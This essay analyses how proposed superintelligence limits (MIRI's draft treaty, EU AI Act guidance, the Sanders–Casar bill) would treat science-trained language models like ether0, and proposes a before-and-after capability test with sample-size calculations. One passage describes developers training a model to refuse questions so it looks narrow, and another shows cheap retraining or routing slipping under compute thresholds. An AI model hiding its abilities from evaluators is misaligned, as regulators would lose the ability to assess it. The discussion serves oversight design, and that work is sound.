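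None of the Commission's examples is a language model trained on science problems. A weather simulator that never learned language can't draft a contract, but the chemistry model ether0 began as a general-purpose assistant.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an actual halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their draft treaty aims to prevent AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. It has three limits on computing power:

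- Governments would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and get approval for it from American and Chinese inspectors.
- The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For post-training, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. Post-training here means any training after pretraining, and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. It permits research on applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, provided the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A technical body could authorise further exceptions, such as for medical technology, and could allow some of them to exceed the 10²⁴ limit under its oversight. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities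 before training it.

An American proposal from September 2026 relies more on capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The summary contains no exemption for science. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs.

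The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design chemical or biological weapons. A specialised chemistry model could have that ability and be useless at everything else, so even an accurate scientific label wouldn't show that a model is harmless.

| Test | Where it appears | Result for a language model trained on chemistry |
|---|---|---|
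| Stated purpose | MIRI's permission for research on specific applications | Exempt, if the regulator accepts that the work advances only chemistry |
| Training data | The Commission's view that training on broad web text points to generality | Depends on whether the regulator counts the pretraining or only the chemistry problems |
| Computing power | The thresholds of the Commission and MIRI | The pretraining may exceed a threshold, but the chemistry stage probably won't |
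| Measured capability | The AI Act's definition and the bill by Sanders and Casar | Depends on tests of the finished model, and under the bill also on how easily someone could modify it |

### Why computing power misses the science stage

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. For a model with 24 billion parameters, such as ether0, reinforcement learning therefore costs about 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. ether0 wrote about 1.3 million answers in its last phase of training. To reach each threshold in that phase, its answers would have needed these average lengths:

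| Threshold | FLOP | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI: approval and monitoring | 10²² | 39,000 |
| European Commission: a modified model needs a new responsible provider | 3.3 × 10²² | 130,000 |
| MIRI: ban on post-training | 10²³ | 390,000 |

Leung and colleagues' materials model had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, about a tenth of the smallest figure. ether0's earlier stages add to its total but are unlikely to close a gap that large.

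A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission's figure in the table applies only if the company can't find out or estimate that amount. The limit is then a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is one of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

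Pretraining is much more likely to exceed these compute thresholds. A model of ether0's size passes 10²³ FLOP after about 700 billion tokens, and developers now commonly use trillions. A regulator can therefore use the thresholds to identify a large general model, but can learn almost nothing from them about how later chemistry training changed it. Commercial developers may use far more compute for reinforcement learning than academic groups do, so some of their science training could exceed the thresholds.

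### The argument that science training builds general ability

Critics of an exemption could argue that a developer might build a general model while calling the work scientific. The argument has five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. **The rule exempts training because its subject is science.** This is only partly true of MIRI's draft, which attaches a condition about general capabilities and keeps its limits on computing power. It would be true of a simpler rule that exempted "scientific AI".
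2. **Developers build scientific models from general ones.** This holds for nearly all the science-trained language models with published results. Most of them started from a Qwen, Llama or Mistral model.
3. **Science training improves other abilities.** The evidence is good for mathematics, which physics training usually improves. It is thin for programming and almost absent for law, conversation and planning.
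4. **The improvement becomes large with enough training.** The best evidence comes from mathematics, not science: in one run by Cheng and colleagues, gains on other subjects grew with the amount of training.
5. **Nobody checks the other abilities.** This depends on the regulator, and a testing requirement would make it false.

The third and fourth premises are the weak ones, but the argument does not need them if the label is broad enough. Scientists write programs, analyse statistics, search the literature, plan experiments and operate software. A company that trains a model for "scientific discovery" could reasonably train it on all of these. The model would then get better at programming and planning through direct practice, without any transfer from chemistry.

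Computer science is a science, so a model trained to run machine-learning experiments could be labeled scientific. It would also be learning to automate AI research, which is one of the dangers Scher and colleagues want to prevent. Their condition about general capabilities would probably keep such a model from being exempt, but an exemption for science without that condition would cover it.

Training methods also transfer between fields more easily than skills do. Researchers first used GRPO for mathematics and now use it for chemistry, biology and programming. If a chemistry company invented a better algorithm, anyone who learned of it could apply it to a general model, even if the chemistry model had no general ability. MIRI's draft restricts major improvements in methods for training general-purpose systems, so its regulators would have to examine the algorithm as well as the project's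 purpose.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

Defenders of an exemption can answer that training on real science problems does little for distant subjects. Hu and colleagues found no transfer to law in their controlled experiment. Specialisation can also remove general abilities, as when ether0 lost its ability to chat. A chemistry model that can still discuss contracts most likely learned to do so before it was trained on chemistry problems.

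There is evidence for each of these points, though for the first it comes mostly from small models and from training in subjects other than science. Together they make it unlikely that a few thousand steps of chemistry training would turn a weak model into a strong general one. But they are about what the training adds, and a regulator also needs to know what the finished model can do. The last point suggests that it may be able to do a lot. The reply is therefore a better defense of science training than of the scientific label, and it shifts much of the concern to the base model.

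That concern is less serious when the base model is already freely available. If a university trains such a model on chemistry, anyone could already have downloaded the original and used its general abilities. Exempting the university's work therefore adds little to the general abilities people can already use, even if the label "narrow" is inaccurate.

If, however, a company pretrains a new and larger model on web text and calls the whole project scientific because the last stage will be chemistry, an exemption would allow it to create a new general model. The exceptions in MIRI's draft for activities such as medical technology carry this risk because they can permit runs above the main limit. As a safeguard, the draft would require governments to give the technical body all the training code and data for such a run, so officials could see that most of the data was ordinary text.

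A scientific label tells a regulator the most about what a model can do when the model has had no general pretraining. The Molecular Transformer is one such model, so a regulator has little reason to test its legal reasoning. A workable exemption could therefore depend on the model's entire training history, including that of any model it was built from.

### Restoring lost abilities

A model can lose access to an ability without losing the underlying knowledge, so further training may restore ether0's ability to converse. If the loss were permanent, it would offer some protection against general use.

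A large loss can be reversed. In one Nemotron-Cascade model, the human-preference stage cut the IFEval score by about 21 points, and the next stage, which rewarded following instructions, raised it by more than that. However, that next stage trained the tested skill directly, and the model had no training comparable to ether0's long training on chemistry alone.

The computing cost of an attempt would be small. Suppose someone fine-tuned ether0 on 10,000 ordinary conversations of 1,000 tokens each:

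10,000 × 1,000 × 6 × 24 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One H100, the chip MIRI's draft uses as its unit of measurement, can perform 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, a single chip would take about 50 minutes to do the work, although the model would need several chips to fit in memory. The total is about one seven-thousandth of MIRI's threshold for monitoring, so a rule using that threshold would not detect it.

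Restoring ether0's ability to converse would cost little, but it might not work. Nobody appears to have published an attempt, and training on 10,000 examples might bring back a friendly tone without the ability to follow a long exchange. It might also make the model worse at chemistry. Averaging ether0's parameters with those of the original Mistral model would cost even less, but there is no published result for that either.

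Restoring ether0's general ability may not be necessary, because anyone who has both ether0 and the Mistral model can write a short program that sends chemistry questions to ether0 and everything else to the Mistral model. A specialised model's lack of general ability is therefore a weak safeguard if the general-purpose model it was built from remains available.

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the bill by Sanders and Casar would cover a model with recoverable abilities. Their summary doesn't define "easily", so a regulator would need to set a limit on the modification, such as a number of examples or hours of computing.

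### A before-and-after test

A regulator could require a developer who claims an exemption to submit two versions of the model, one from before the science training and one from after it. The test could work as follows:

1. **Choose distant subjects.** The tests should cover several fields with no close connection to the training problems, such as law, medicine, planning, programming and conversation. If the developer trained on programming as part of its scientific work, a programming gain still counts as general ability. The questions should be new and secret, so that neither version can have memorised them.
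2. **Control the answer format.** Both versions get the same worked examples in the prompt and enough room to finish their answers. Graders accept a correct answer in any form and don't know which version wrote it. Lyu's rescoring of old answers showed how much of an apparent gain can disappear at this step.
3. **Test both versions as they are.** These scores show what an ordinary user would get.
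4. **Retrain both versions lightly and test them again.** The regulator fine-tunes each version on the same small set of general conversations, which contains no material from the test subjects. It repeats this with a few different random seeds and learning rates, because a single attempt might fail for technical reasons.

The base model also needs the retraining, or the regulator could mistake the effect of the conversations for an effect of the chemistry. Imagine these scores on legal questions, in per cent:

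| | Before chemistry training | After chemistry training |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 60 | 35 |
| After light retraining | 62 | 61 |

The chemistry model looks much worse at law as submitted, but retraining recovers nearly all of the 25-point loss, so most of that loss came from how the model answered. Although the chemistry training added no legal ability, the model isn't narrow, because anyone could restore its score to 61% for very little money. A score of 70% after retraining would have been evidence that the chemistry training had improved legal reasoning and that a poor answer format had hidden the gain. A score still near 35% would suggest that the ability was gone, or at least couldn't be recovered on that budget.

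Retraining also makes it harder for developers to cheat. A developer who wants an exemption has a reason to make its model look narrow, for example by training it to refuse legal questions. Light retraining would probably undo a simple refusal, though perhaps not more elaborate ways of hiding what the model can do.

The model's score after chemistry training shows whether it is narrow now. The difference between the two columns shows whether science training creates general ability, which matters for deciding whether to exempt such training in future. Attributing that difference to science in particular would require a third version of the model, trained on an equal number of problems from another field, but a regulator who only wants to classify the model doesn't need one.

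### How many questions the test needs

Small benchmarks can't settle whether a model has improved by a few points. Suppose two models each answer about half of the questions correctly. If their results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions each model answers. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 / 198), or about 10 percentage points either way. A measured gain of 6 points would be compatible with a true gain of 16 or a loss of 4.

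To plan a test, the regulator must also decide how often it is willing to miss a real difference. With 80% power, the test detects a true difference of size d four times out of five. The required number of questions is

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 0.84 comes from the choice of 80% power. For a difference of 3 points, n is 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 questions per model. With 198 questions, the true difference would have to be about 14 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

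Giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one can reduce the number considerably. What matters then is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, s:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) / d²

| Share of questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|
| 50% (as with two unrelated models) | 4,350 |
| 20% | 1,730 |
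| 10% | 860 |

A science-trained model and its base model will often give the same answer, so a paired test of one or two thousand questions per subject may be enough. Sampling several answers to each question reduces the noise from randomness in the model's output, but it can't make up for too few questions.

Testing more subjects also raises the chance of a false alarm. If six independent subjects are each tested at the usual 5% level and none has really changed, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by six. For two independent models, that raises the number of questions needed in each subject from about 4,400 to about 6,700.

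If the regulator exempts any model without a statistically significant gain, developers will have an incentive to use small tests. On a test of 198 questions, even a 9-point gain on law could fail to reach significance. A better rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that any gain is probably below a stated limit. If two models scored the same on 4,400 questions each, the margin of error would be about 2 points, which would rule out a gain of 3 at the usual level of confidence. The developer would also need to show that the retrained model scores low enough to count as narrow, since a base model that was already strong may gain little from retraining.

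Few regulators have been ready to rely on such tests. In its 2025 consultation, the EU's AI Office considered capability benchmarks "too immature" to classify general-purpose models, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final guidelines allow for the European Commission to consider benchmarks later.

Such a test also comes too late for a regulator to use it in deciding whether a run should start. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body could demand copies of a model during training and pause the run if they showed worrying abilities, which could partly solve this problem. A regulator could grant a scientific exemption provisionally, based on the training plan and the base model, and withdraw it if an intermediate copy did too well on law or planning after light retraining.
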